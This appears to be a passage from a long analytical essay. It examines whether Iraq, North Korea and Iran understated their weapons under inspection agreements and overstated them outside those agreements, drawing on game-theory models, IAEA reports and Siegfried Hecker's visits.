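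The model's assumption that inspectors are perfect also matters. It means an unarmed country can prove that it is unarmed whenever it likes, so it leaves rivals in doubt only by choice. Real inspectors can visit sites and count what they find, but they can't easily show that nothing is hidden elsewhere.

The big power also can't promise to spare a country that turns out to be unarmed. If it could, a weak country would have no reason to hide its weakness. Forgoing inspections partly substitutes for that promise, since an opportunist who doesn't know a country is unarmed may leave it alone. Finally, Baliga and Sjöström leave out prestige. A government that wanted credit at home for its weapons would find it hard to keep quiet about them.

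They contrast their model with one that Joel Sobel published in 1992, in which military strength is fixed. In Sobel's model too, doubt protects weak countries, and strong ones dislike it because it stops them from exploiting the weak. But because strength is fixed, doubt can't reduce the number of weapons, so strong countries gain nothing from it.

In two later models, the attacker instead strikes because it fears weapons. One is Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arms investment. The other is in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), where a big power wants to attack a small power that has a bomb or nearly has one, and otherwise to hold back. The big power's intelligence service is right more than half the time but not always. Some small-power leaders would lose so much face by admitting inspectors that they would rather suffer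 an attack.

In the equilibrium of Jelnov and colleagues' model, the big power may attack after a refusal even when the small power has no bomb and the big power's intelligence has correctly reported this. Less reliable intelligence never makes the small power less likely to build a bomb, and over some range it makes it more likely, which is the opposite of ambiguity's effect on arming in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Jelnov and colleagues also find that a big power with very accurate intelligence is more hesitant to attack, even after a report that there is a bomb, because the prospect of detection has already changed what the small power does.

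The models differ on whether doubt deters or invites an attack because they differ on what the attacker fears. A country that faces both kinds of enemy is in trouble, since the doubt that deters one invites the other to attack. On the usual account, Iraq was in this position, with doubt holding off Iran but inviting an attack by the United States.

### The case that Saddam was bluffing

Saddam valued weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological arms, because he thought they had worked. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by Charles Duelfer and the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the war of 1980–88, that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will, and that fear of his arsenal had kept the American-led coalition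 from going beyond the liberation of Kuwait in 1991. Iran remained the main enemy, and in April 2001 it fired more than 60 missiles at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group that worked with Iraqi intelligence.

A leader with those beliefs and no weapons might well want Iran to think he still had some. But Saddam also needed the United Nations to certify that he had none, because Iraq's right to export oil depended on it. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he thought the UN's failure to reach a conclusion made Iran hesitate, and he worried that inspections would expose Iraq's vulnerability. He compared their effect to that of a warrior disabling a strong arm by striking the wrist. His adviser Ali Hassan al-Majid told interrogators that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak.

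Two other accounts support this one. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned Saddam after his capture, got him to say that he had feared an Iranian invasion. According to *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023), Piro concluded from this that Saddam had got rid of the weapons but left some doubt to deter Iran.

The other account comes from Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who worked on an American study of the Iraqi leadership that drew on interviews with former officials. Baliga and Sjöström quote their report that Saddam told his inner circle there were no WMD and "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The study also found senior officials who, months after the war, still thought Iraq might have weapons hidden somewhere. One Iraqi general named the supposed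 strategy "deterrence by doubt".

Iraq's case would fit Baliga and Sjöström's model well. Sanctions had made weapons very expensive, Iran might have exploited visible weakness, and Iraq could leave Iran in doubt without spending anything.

### What is wrong with it

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what prisoners said after the invasion. *Regime Strategic Intent* warns that they feared prosecution and that many used the same techniques to deflect blame. Even so, they don't describe a policy of deception. Al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed using deception as a policy. A former minister blamed Saddam's ego for his failure to admit that the weapons programme was ineffective, but also said that Saddam never talked openly about bluffing.

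The captured records should be better evidence than the interviews, because Saddam's government taped its high-level meetings almost obsessively. On one tape, from January 1991, he asks for germ and chemical weapons to be ready for use against Saudi and Israeli cities. If he was willing to say that on tape, he had little reason to avoid mentioning a bluff. Yet according to Helfont, scholars have found no sign of deterrence by doubt in millions of pages of records, and there is no solid evidence that any Iraqi claimed before 2003 that the country still had WMD. The general who coined the phrase later withdrew it, saying that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam had never stated or hinted that Iraq had WMD. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on the same records, also finds no new evidence for the theory.

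Iraq's motive for leaving Iran in doubt may also have been weaker than it looks. *Regime Strategic Intent* reports that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders saw Iran more as a long-term danger than an imminent one.

An archive can't prove that Saddam never had the idea of bluffing, because a bluff that consists of saying nothing may leave no documents. The account from Woods and his colleagues is the hardest evidence to dismiss because it describes an actual decision, but it shows Saddam declining to clear up a doubt that already existed. Explaining where that doubt came from requires going back to 1991.

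### 1991: secret weapons, then secret destruction

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme, and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, all under international supervision. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles but hid its nuclear and biological programmes. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, had argued successfully that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already knew about.

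The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July he ordered Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret, and Iraq kept no proper record of what it destroyed. A later CIA assessment, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, concluded that the Iraqis had hoped to make their false declarations "correct in a legalistic sense".

To see why this failed, suppose a country has 80 banned missiles, declares 30 and secretly destroys the other 50. Its declaration is now accurate. But an inspector who finds papers showing that it once had 80 can't tell whether the other 50 were destroyed or hidden, and the country can't prove that it destroyed them. One of Saddam's advisers, Amir al-Sa'adi, later said that the decision to destroy weapons secretly had done Iraq as much harm as the decision to invade Kuwait.

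Iraq kept hiding its past weapons work after it had destroyed most of the weapons. Workers stripped a uranium enrichment laboratory at Rashdiya down to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without traces of uranium. When inspectors produced evidence about other sites, Iraq admitted what those sites had been for. American officials called this "cheat and retreat". Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist in charge of the Rashdiya cover-up, at first thought the aim was to restart the nuclear programme later. By 1993 he had decided that the deceptions were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure, because the inspectors had already removed the machinery.

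The two main explanations of Iraq's conduct are that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he had weapons and that he wanted sanctions to end quickly. His careful erasure of the weapons' traces fits the second explanation better. It was a risky but sensible way to get sanctions lifted, and it would have worked if the inspectors had been less skilled.

### 1995: the admission that made things worse

By the summer of 1995, international support for the sanctions was weakening. In July, Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads, a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War, and a network of illegal suppliers in Europe.

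Saddam's officials listed what Kamil knew and noted whether Iraq had declared it. They then moved boxes of documents to a chicken farm he owned, hinted to the inspectors that they should look there, and blamed him for the concealment. The CIA later thought that this was a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended that year.

At the time, outsiders drew the opposite conclusion. Inspectors learned that Iraq had done more than they suspected to arm bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks with biological agents. They inferred that Iraq had fooled them for years and would confess only when caught. Both inferences were correct about the past, but they made the inspectors more suspicious just as Iraq was becoming more truthful.

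*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a trap in which both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that sanctions would end. Saddam's control over his officials made it worse, because subordinates feared that disclosing something new would anger him, even if he had authorised it. *Regime Strategic Intent* gives examples of the pressure on officials. In 1991 Kamil said that he would order scientists to hide all evidence of the biological programme in their homes. In 1996 the leadership made weapons scientists sign a promise, under threat of execution, to hand over any documents they had at home. The next year another minister made his employees sign statements that they had none, and they handed over rooms full of paper. Under such conditions, a false declaration may not reflect a decision by anyone at the top.

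*Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on Braut-Hegghammer's account but argues that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In the recorded meetings, Saddam's advisers consistently recommend a policy of admitting only what they think the UN already knows, for fear that anything new would bring more punishment. Mismanagement seems to explain more after 1995, when the leaders wanted to disclose but had trouble collecting everything they had told people to hide.

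### 1998: inspectors at the palace door

After the chicken farm, the inspectors investigated the concealment itself, which led them to the people who guarded Saddam. Gregory Koblentz, whose argument Helfont summarises, points out that Iraq had entrusted its deception programme to the Special Security Organization, which also protected the government against coups by spying on other spies and on members of the ruling Baath Party. By then the United States had attempted a coup, and its intelligence agencies had penetrated the UN inspection programme. To account for past deceptions, Saddam would have had to open his personal security service to people who were trying to overthrow him. He refused, and American analysts assumed that he was hiding weapons.

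This explains why so many confrontations in the late 1990s were over palaces and other sensitive sites. It is a weaker explanation for events in 1991, when the same agencies were hiding real weapons and equipment.

Saddam had also concluded that cooperation brought him nothing. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. At a meeting that year, Saddam told his colleagues that they might suspect Iraq of still hiding chemical weapons and missiles, but that it had "nothing; not even one screw."

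If Saddam was bluffing, he was not bluffing the people in the room. He could still have been bluffing Iran, but this makes it harder to argue that he left his own leadership guessing as part of the bluff.

### 2002 and 2003: the inspectors return

New inspectors arrived in November 2002, while the United States was threatening war. Their head, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for them to interview. This fits poorly with deterrence by doubt, because Saddam was now trying to remove the doubt he supposedly needed. *Sanctions with Inspectors* predicts defiance from a government that expects to suffer whatever it does, and concedes that its theory fails here.

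There was little for the inspectors to find, and they concerned themselves with missiles that exceeded the permitted range by 30 kilometres. Even Iraq's honest preparations for inspections looked like concealment. American intelligence intercepted Iraqi orders to cleanse a site before a visit, and in February 2003, the month before the invasion, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the UN as evidence of a cover-up. Iraqi records later showed that the officials were afraid residue from a programme that had ended long before would cause a false positive.

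Debs and Monteiro argue that the war was caused by Saddam's inability to commit himself not to build nuclear weapons, together with American fears of not detecting a programme in time. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had made those fears much worse, and a war with Iraq looked likely to bring far fewer losses than one with North Korea, which could have done heavy damage with conventional weapons. They accept that Saddam may have wanted Iran and Israel to remain unsure, but they don't think his need to address several audiences caused the war, since he had been doing that for more than a decade.

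Other evidence suggests that the American decision to invade didn't depend on the weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes President George W. Bush as saying in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 that the United States would invade even if Saddam left. If so, no Iraqi statement could have prevented the war, however credible. The invasion is therefore poor evidence of how being disbelieved harms a state. There is better evidence that people disbelieved Iraq, including many outside the Bush administration who had started doing so years earlier.

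### A true claim that carried no weight

Iraq's main official claims can be scored in the same way as Arland's:

| Date | Iraq's official position | Best evidence of the truth | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Declares no nuclear or biological weapons programme | Iraq had both | Too low |
| July 1995 | Made biological agents but never put them in weapons | It had filled bombs and missile warheads | Too low |
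| Late 1990s to 2003 | Has no banned weapons | Largely true | Close to zero |

Iraq's claim that it had no weapons left became roughly accurate years before its claims about past weapons did. Inspectors could check the past claims against documents, suppliers and defectors, but the claim that nothing was left rested largely on Iraq's word, so they had to judge it partly by the accuracy of the past claims.

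A denial is weaker evidence when a country that is hiding weapons is unlikely to confess. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is hiding weapons, and that a country with none will always say so. If a country that is hiding weapons would confess half the time, a denial lowers the inspector's estimate to 33%. If it would confess only one time in ten, a denial lowers the estimate only to 47%. Iraq had shown itself to be the second sort of country. After 1995, inspectors would have expected it to deny having weapons whether or not it had any, so its denial was weak evidence even though it was true.

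Iraq's intentions are harder to judge. *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Saddam meant to rebuild his WMD once sanctions ended. Many officials had heard him say this or inferred it, and he told scientists to keep plans in their heads. But there was no written plan, and his former science adviser, who expected him to rebuild, never heard him say so explicitly. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that he gave up this hedge soon after the Gulf War. If *Regime Strategic Intent* is right, Iraq was still understating its plans after it had stopped understating its weapons.

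Before there were inspectors to satisfy, Saddam sometimes tried to look stronger than he was. In April 1990 he threatened to "make fire eat up half of Israel", and in the same speech he denied having a nuclear weapons programme. He had the chemical weapons behind the threat, but the denial was false. In February 1991 he announced that his Al Husayn missile could carry nuclear warheads, though Iraq was still a few years from producing a warhead. That is the clearest case of exaggeration, and it came during wartime, before Resolution 687 gave him a reason to look disarmed. Under the agreement, his government's false statements understated its weapons, and they contributed more to the doubt that remained in 2003 than any known plan to frighten Iran did.

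## Did North Korea understate its weapons under agreements and overstate them outside?

North Korea allows a better comparison than Iraq, which was under inspection for most of the years in which outsiders could check its claims. North Korea has spent long stretches both inside and outside nuclear agreements, under the same ruling family and with the same main enemy. It left important things out of its declarations under those agreements. It sometimes exaggerated when it was outside them, mostly about missiles and a hydrogen bomb, but two of its most surprising boasts were true.

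A country can make a bomb from plutonium or from highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactor fuel, and a chemical plant separates it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Enrichment uses centrifuges, joined into groups called cascades, to concentrate the form of uranium that a bomb needs. Satellites can detect steam from a reactor's cooling tower, but a centrifuge hall looks like any other large building. North Korea began with plutonium. Its small reactor at Yongbyon makes about 6 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

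Nikitin (2013) gives the history in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress. In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections. In the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and other help. That deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea left the NPT soon afterwards. From 2003 it negotiated with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia in the six-party talks, which produced new commitments in 2007. North Korea expelled the last inspectors in April 2009.

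### The 1992 plutonium declaration

Before North Korea made its first declaration in May 1992, the IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly, according to a United Nations account. The declaration added the Yongbyon reactor, two much larger reactors under construction, a fuel plant and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. But North Korea said it had reprocessed spent fuel there only once, in 1990, and it presented only about 62 grams of plutonium.

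Inspectors could check North Korea's account chemically. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains, so a plutonium sample indicates how long its fuel was in the reactor. The waste from a batch should also match the plutonium separated from it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the plutonium didn't fit the fuel history North Korea had given, and that the plutonium and waste didn't match each other or fit the account of a single batch.

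The IAEA asked to see two sites at Yongbyon that it thought held nuclear waste. Its officials had already visited one, a building under military control, but they saw only the visible floor and later learned of another below ground. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance with its inspection agreement.

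In a paper for a United Nations (1995) conference on the NPT, North Korea blamed a calculation error by the IAEA and said that liquid from an earlier plutonium experiment had gone into the waste tank.

The samples suggest the declaration was too low, but they don't show by how much. The IAEA said the undeclared plutonium could be "grams or kilograms". Nikitin cites an estimate that North Korea separated no more than 10 kilograms before 1994, so the error could be anywhere from trivial to more than a bomb's worth. Thirty years after the declaration, the IAEA (2022) still could not confirm that it was correct and complete.

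### Denying enrichment

In October 2002, American diplomats reportedly presented North Korean officials with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. The Americans said the officials admitted to the programme, but North Korea then publicly denied it. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, is the best outside witness to what followed, having visited the country seven times between 2004 and 2010. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) describes the dispute as a difference between what the North Koreans believe they said and what the Americans believe they heard. His hosts gave his group a Korean text of the vice foreign minister's words.

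Whatever the minister said in 2002, North Korea's later denials are easier to check. In January 2004 another vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, told Hecker's group that North Korea had no enrichment programme, and no facilities, equipment or scientists for one. But Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

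American intelligence agencies were less sure of the programme's size. In 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for at least two weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade. By 2007 American officials had only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing. It remains unclear whether the 2002 estimate was too high, because the IAEA has since reported on an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, whose early history is uncertain.

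The six-party agreement of 2007 required a "complete and correct" declaration. The one North Korea gave China on 26 June 2008 included a figure for plutonium but, by all accounts, left out enrichment. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch, 2009) describes a separate "confidential minute" in which North Korea reportedly admitted nothing about enrichment and only "acknowledged" that the United States was concerned about it. The declaration also reportedly omitted how many bombs North Korea had and where it made and stored them.

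Washington shares responsibility for these gaps, since it had apparently agreed to them that April. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Delivers Nuclear Declaration* reports that the U.S. negotiator, Christopher Hill, said two days before the delivery that the declaration would not cover the weapons themselves. Because of the omissions, North Korea did not have to lie about these matters in writing or admit to them. An omission that both sides negotiated still makes a declaration too low, but it doesn't deceive the other side.

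The plutonium figure is harder to judge. *More on the NORK declaration* (2008), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, repeated a press report of 37 kilograms, while later reports gave 30.8. Both figures may be right. According to NTI's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium*, North Korea said it had separated 30.8 kilograms, and fuel it had not yet reprocessed would probably bring the total to about 38.

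Niksch reports an American intelligence estimate of 50 to 60 kilograms of plutonium, which would make North Korea's declared figure of 30.8 kilograms too low by at least 19. But Nikitin puts the range of estimates at 30 to 50 kilograms, and the declared figure falls just inside it. In 2010 Hecker estimated the stock at 24 to 42 kilograms, although by then North Korea had used some plutonium in tests and separated more. The true amount is too uncertain to score the plutonium figure, and the clear understatement in 2008 was about uranium.

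Samples from Yongbyon might have narrowed the range. North Korea handed over more than 18,000 documents but insisted that it had never agreed to sampling, and the parties failed to resolve the dispute that December. Samples had revealed the inconsistencies in 1992, so North Korea had reason to refuse them if it was hiding plutonium. Or it might have refused only to stop outsiders from working out how many bombs it could make.

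### Plutonium in a jar

By January 2004 North Korea had left the NPT and announced that it had reprocessed all 8,000 spent fuel rods stored at Yongbyon. Hecker thought his hosts had invited him because they feared the Americans didn't believe this. They took him to the storage pool and let him choose a closed canister at random, and it was empty. Then they brought two glass jars to a conference room and said one held 200 grams of plutonium metal. That jar felt heavy in Hecker's gloved hand and slightly warm, though the building was cold. A radiation counter reacted to the box that held the jars, but without better instruments he couldn't be sure what the metal was.

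North Korea's boast was true. It did reprocess the rods, which held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, according to slides by Hecker published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

His hosts also wanted him to conclude that they had a nuclear "deterrent", a word he found they used very ambiguously. They had offered evidence of the ingredient for a bomb, but he told them he had seen nothing to show that they could build one, let alone put it on a missile. When he asked to meet people who could discuss this, they said there wasn't enough time.

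Even this much openness worried Kim Gye Gwan. He warned the visitors that Washington might move against North Korea if they reported at home that it was already nuclear-armed. When they met again later, he asked whether the United States would hold back if it decided that North Korea had crossed a red line. Baliga and Sjöström quote his remark in their paper on ambiguity. Kim wanted the Americans to be impressed enough to negotiate but not alarmed enough to attack, so he had reasons to both overstate and understate North Korea's weapons to the same audience.

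### The 2006 test

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Chinese officials later said that North Korea had told them in advance to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons, equal to 4,000 tons of TNT. The US government detected radioactive debris, which confirmed that the test was nuclear, but put the yield below 1 kiloton. Hecker (2006) reports in *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* that most estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 kiloton. By those estimates, the forecast was at least 3 kilotons too high.

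The figure was therefore an overstatement, but probably not a bluff. North Korea gave it privately to a friendly government, about two hours before seismographs would measure the blast. It was also modest compared with the first tests of seven other countries, which had yielded between about 10 and 60 kilotons. The record would look the same if North Korea had made an honest forecast and the device had underperformed. North Korean officials exaggerated more clearly afterwards, when they told Hecker that the test had been "powerful and fully successful". Chinese nuclear specialists called it successful but imperfect.

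On the same trip, the director of Yongbyon told the visiting Americans that he had lowered the reactor's temperature mainly to avoid damaging its fuel. He also said that work on a larger reactor, which would have raised plutonium output tenfold, had barely progressed because factories elsewhere weren't ready. A government that exaggerated whenever no agreement restrained it would not have let him admit these problems.

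### The centrifuge hall

In June 2009, after leaving the talks, North Korea announced that it would begin enriching uranium, and in September it said its experiments had succeeded. Hecker wrote in an article for the American Physical Society that he had believed for years that the country had some kind of enrichment programme, but expected no more than a few small cascades. On 12 November 2010, his hosts took him to a building he had last seen as a fuel-rod workshop. Through a window he saw a clean, modern hall full of centrifuges, and the chief engineer said there were 2,000.

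This was far more than Hecker and most other analysts had estimated. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that his hosts reminded him they had announced their plans the year before: "no one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker."

He couldn't confirm the engineers' claim that the plant was already running, but he thought it was or soon could be. The engineers also said a new power reactor would operate in 2012, but they missed that date by more than a decade.

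The visit also showed that North Korea had understated its enrichment work. During all six of Hecker's earlier trips, its officials had told him that there was none. American officials knew that the plant hadn't existed in April 2009, when the last inspectors left (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). North Korea can hardly have gone from no enrichment work to 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months, so it must have been developing the technology while denying it, probably at another site.

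His hosts continued to play down the plant's purpose, saying it would make fuel for the power reactor. Its size suited that job, but with its cascades rearranged it could also make up to 40 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium a year. They were showing off a capability while denying a military use for it, much as Iran was.

### Missiles and a hydrogen bomb

North Korea's clearest exaggerations came after 2010, when it had no inspectors to satisfy. In April 2012 it paraded what looked like new intercontinental missiles through Pyongyang. Two German engineers, Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker, studied photographs and concluded that the missiles were crude mock-ups. Other analysts thought the mock-ups might represent a real design at an early stage. North Korea first flew intercontinental-range missiles in 2017, and those had different designs from the ones paraded in 2012.

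In January 2016 North Korea said that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. The White House said its initial analysis wasn't consistent with a successful test of one. The seismic signal was about as strong as that of the 2013 test, which South Korea's defence ministry had put at 6 to 7 kilotons, and a full hydrogen bomb would normally be many times more powerful. North Korea might have tested a "boosted" device, which uses a little fusion fuel to strengthen an ordinary atomic bomb. If so, calling it a hydrogen bomb was an exaggeration rather than a complete fabrication. Its next claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, in September 2017, followed a far larger explosion and was much more believable.

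The third case is still in dispute. In March 2022 North Korea said it had launched the Hwasong-17, its largest missile at the time. South Korea's defence ministry told legislators that the missile was probably an older Hwasong-15, partly because shadows in the official film didn't match the time of the launch. Another missile had failed near Pyongyang eight days earlier, and the ministry suggested that the government wanted to reassure residents who had seen it. If so, North Korea meant the false part of its claim mainly for its own people. The missile reached an altitude of more than 6,000 kilometres, so the launch demonstrated intercontinental range whichever model it was.

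These boasts seem to have been premature more than baseless. Within about five years North Korea had flown intercontinental missiles, tested a much more powerful bomb and, by most accounts, launched a Hwasong-17. An outsider who scored the claims only at the end of that period might wrongly mark them as true, so scorers have to judge each claim by the capability North Korea had when it made the claim.

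### The sites shown since 2024

Since September 2024, North Korean state media have published photographs of leader Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuge halls. The IAEA has confirmed much of the expansion that state media have advertised. In September 2026 it reported that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades and that an expanded annex at Kangson had started operating (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). Twenty-eight cascades the size of those Hecker saw would contain more than 9,000 centrifuges. In November the agency reported that North Korea had also extended its original Yongbyon plant and finished the extension's exterior by late October.

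The IAEA isn't a fully independent check on North Korea's claims, because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and public material, including North Korea's own photographs. These photographs are good evidence that an enrichment hall exists, but they show little about how much uranium it produces or how many other halls there are. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that four enrichment plants were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Outsiders can therefore accept that the sites on display are real without knowing whether the overall picture overstates or understates the programme.

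North Korea's motives have changed too. Under the earlier agreements, it had a reason to look weak because it hoped to gain fuel oil and sanctions relief by appearing to give up its weapons. Experts cited by The Straits Times think it now wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to UN sanctions while keeping its weapons, which gives it a reason to look strong.

### Treaty status or a growing programme?

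| Claim | Setting | Best evidence of the truth | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992: reprocessed fuel only once | NPT inspections | Samples didn't fit | Probably too low |
| 2002 to 2009: no enrichment | Agreed Framework, then talks | A programme almost certainly existed | Too low |
| 2004: reprocessed 8,000 rods | Outside the NPT | True | Close to zero |
| 2006: test will yield 4 kilotons | Outside the NPT | Under 1 kiloton | Too high |
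| 2008: separated 30.8 kg of plutonium | Six-party agreement | Estimates from 30 to 60 kg | No score |
| 2010: 2,000 centrifuges | No agreement in force | Hecker saw a hall of about that size | Close to zero |
| 2012: new missiles on parade | No agreement in force | Probably mock-ups | Too high |
| 2016: hydrogen bomb | No agreement in force | Probably a smaller device | Probably too high |
| 2022: Hwasong-17 launch | No agreement in force | Disputed | Probably too high |

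None of North Korea's declarations under an agreement was clearly an overstatement. Outside agreements, its claims about facilities and materials were mostly accurate, but it exaggerated its finished weapons.

The programme's growth may explain part of this, but the timing of North Korea's statements about enrichment suggests that negotiations also held it back. North Korea had little to show in 1992 and a great deal by 2024, and a state has reason to hide a programme small enough to destroy easily and to display one large enough to deter attack. If growth alone decided what it revealed, North Korea should have been more open about enrichment in 2008, when it had already tested a bomb, than in 2004, but it admitted nothing in either year. Within about two months of leaving the talks, it announced that it would enrich uranium.

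This evidence is hard to interpret because North Korea began building the Yongbyon centrifuge plant in the spring of 2009, so it had something new to show at almost the same time as it lost a reason to hide its programme.

Hecker's first visit is a better test of these explanations. Within a few days, North Korean officials showed him their plutonium and denied having any enrichment programme. They made both claims to the same visitors, while North Korea was outside the NPT and its nuclear programme was at the same stage, so neither treaty status nor the programme's growth can explain why only the first was true.

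The most likely explanation is that only the plutonium admission would help North Korea in negotiations. North Korea was offering to freeze its plutonium work in return for concessions, and Kim Gye Gwan told the group that they would see at Yongbyon how important a freeze would be. Proof of plutonium made his offer more valuable. But the United States had accused North Korea of enriching uranium in violation of the Agreed Framework. Admitting to enrichment would have conceded that North Korea had broken that agreement and given the Americans something else to demand. So even when no agreement was in force, both a past agreement and a possible future one could encourage understatement.

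### How much one country can show

The pattern is weaker than it looks in a table. If each claim were equally likely to overstate or understate North Korea's capabilities, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that both scored claims under agreements would understate them and all four inaccurate claims outside agreements would overstate them. But North Korea's enrichment denials were one decision repeated for years, and the parade, the hydrogen bomb and the missile film all came from the same propaganda system. If the six claims reflect only two independent decisions, the chance rises to 1 in 4.

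Outsiders also find exaggerations more easily than understatements. Seismographs can measure an explosion within minutes, but analysts still don't know how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992. They also missed a centrifuge hall in the middle of a site they had been watching for years, until North Korea invited Hecker to see it in 2010. Outsiders have probably missed more understatements than exaggerations, including some from periods when North Korea was boasting about other things.

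One country's record can't show how often governments lie in each direction, but it can disprove a general rule. North Korea's record disproves the rule that a secretive government is bluffing whenever it announces a surprising capability. Anyone who dismissed its 2009 enrichment announcements as a bluff, perhaps because its 2006 test had fallen short, would have been badly wrong by the following year.

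## What happened when Iran advertised its capability and denied wanting a bomb?

In 2015 Iran gave up part of its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed what it had built since, and they attacked again in 2026. Unlike North Korea, Iran stayed in the NPT, so for more than two decades it had to satisfy inspectors and impress rivals at the same time. Its leaders advertised what their centrifuges could do and denied wanting a weapon, while its officials told inspectors about new plants late or incompletely.

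Outsiders can check much of this record because inspectors measured Iran's uranium until June 2025. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons use about 90%.

### Plants declared late

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran hadn't told the IAEA about the plant, but that may not have broken the rules. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the original version of a rule called Code 3.1 normally didn't require states to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

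Iran more clearly understated its earlier work. In early 2003 it told inspectors that it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. That October it admitted testing them with uranium gas, which it had imported in 1991 and never reported. The IAEA concluded in November that Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years, but said it had so far found no evidence that the hidden work was for weapons.

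In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version of Code 3.1, which required it to submit the design of a nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old version, but the IAEA said Iran couldn't make that change alone. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the plant publicly. Iran said work on it had begun in 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

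Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, still defends this record. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* quotes his statement of 29 November 2026 that Iran put plants underground to protect them from attack, not to keep them secret. The danger was real, and a government that expects air strikes has a reason to hide a site's location from everyone. Eslami also said that all of Iran's facilities, wherever they were, had been under IAEA supervision, but Natanz and Fordow were under construction before inspectors knew of them, and no inspector has yet seen a plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025.

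### Boasts that came true later

Iran at first overstated its enrichment work. On 9 April 2007 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran was producing nuclear fuel on an industrial scale. That month inspectors counted 1,312 centrifuges running on small amounts of uranium gas, at a plant designed for about 50,000. By November there were 2,952, or 6% of the planned number.

As with North Korea, Iran's later claims were more accurate than its early exaggeration. In April 2021, two days after sabotage cut the power at Natanz, Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60%, and inspectors confirmed within a week that it had started. By June 2025 Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

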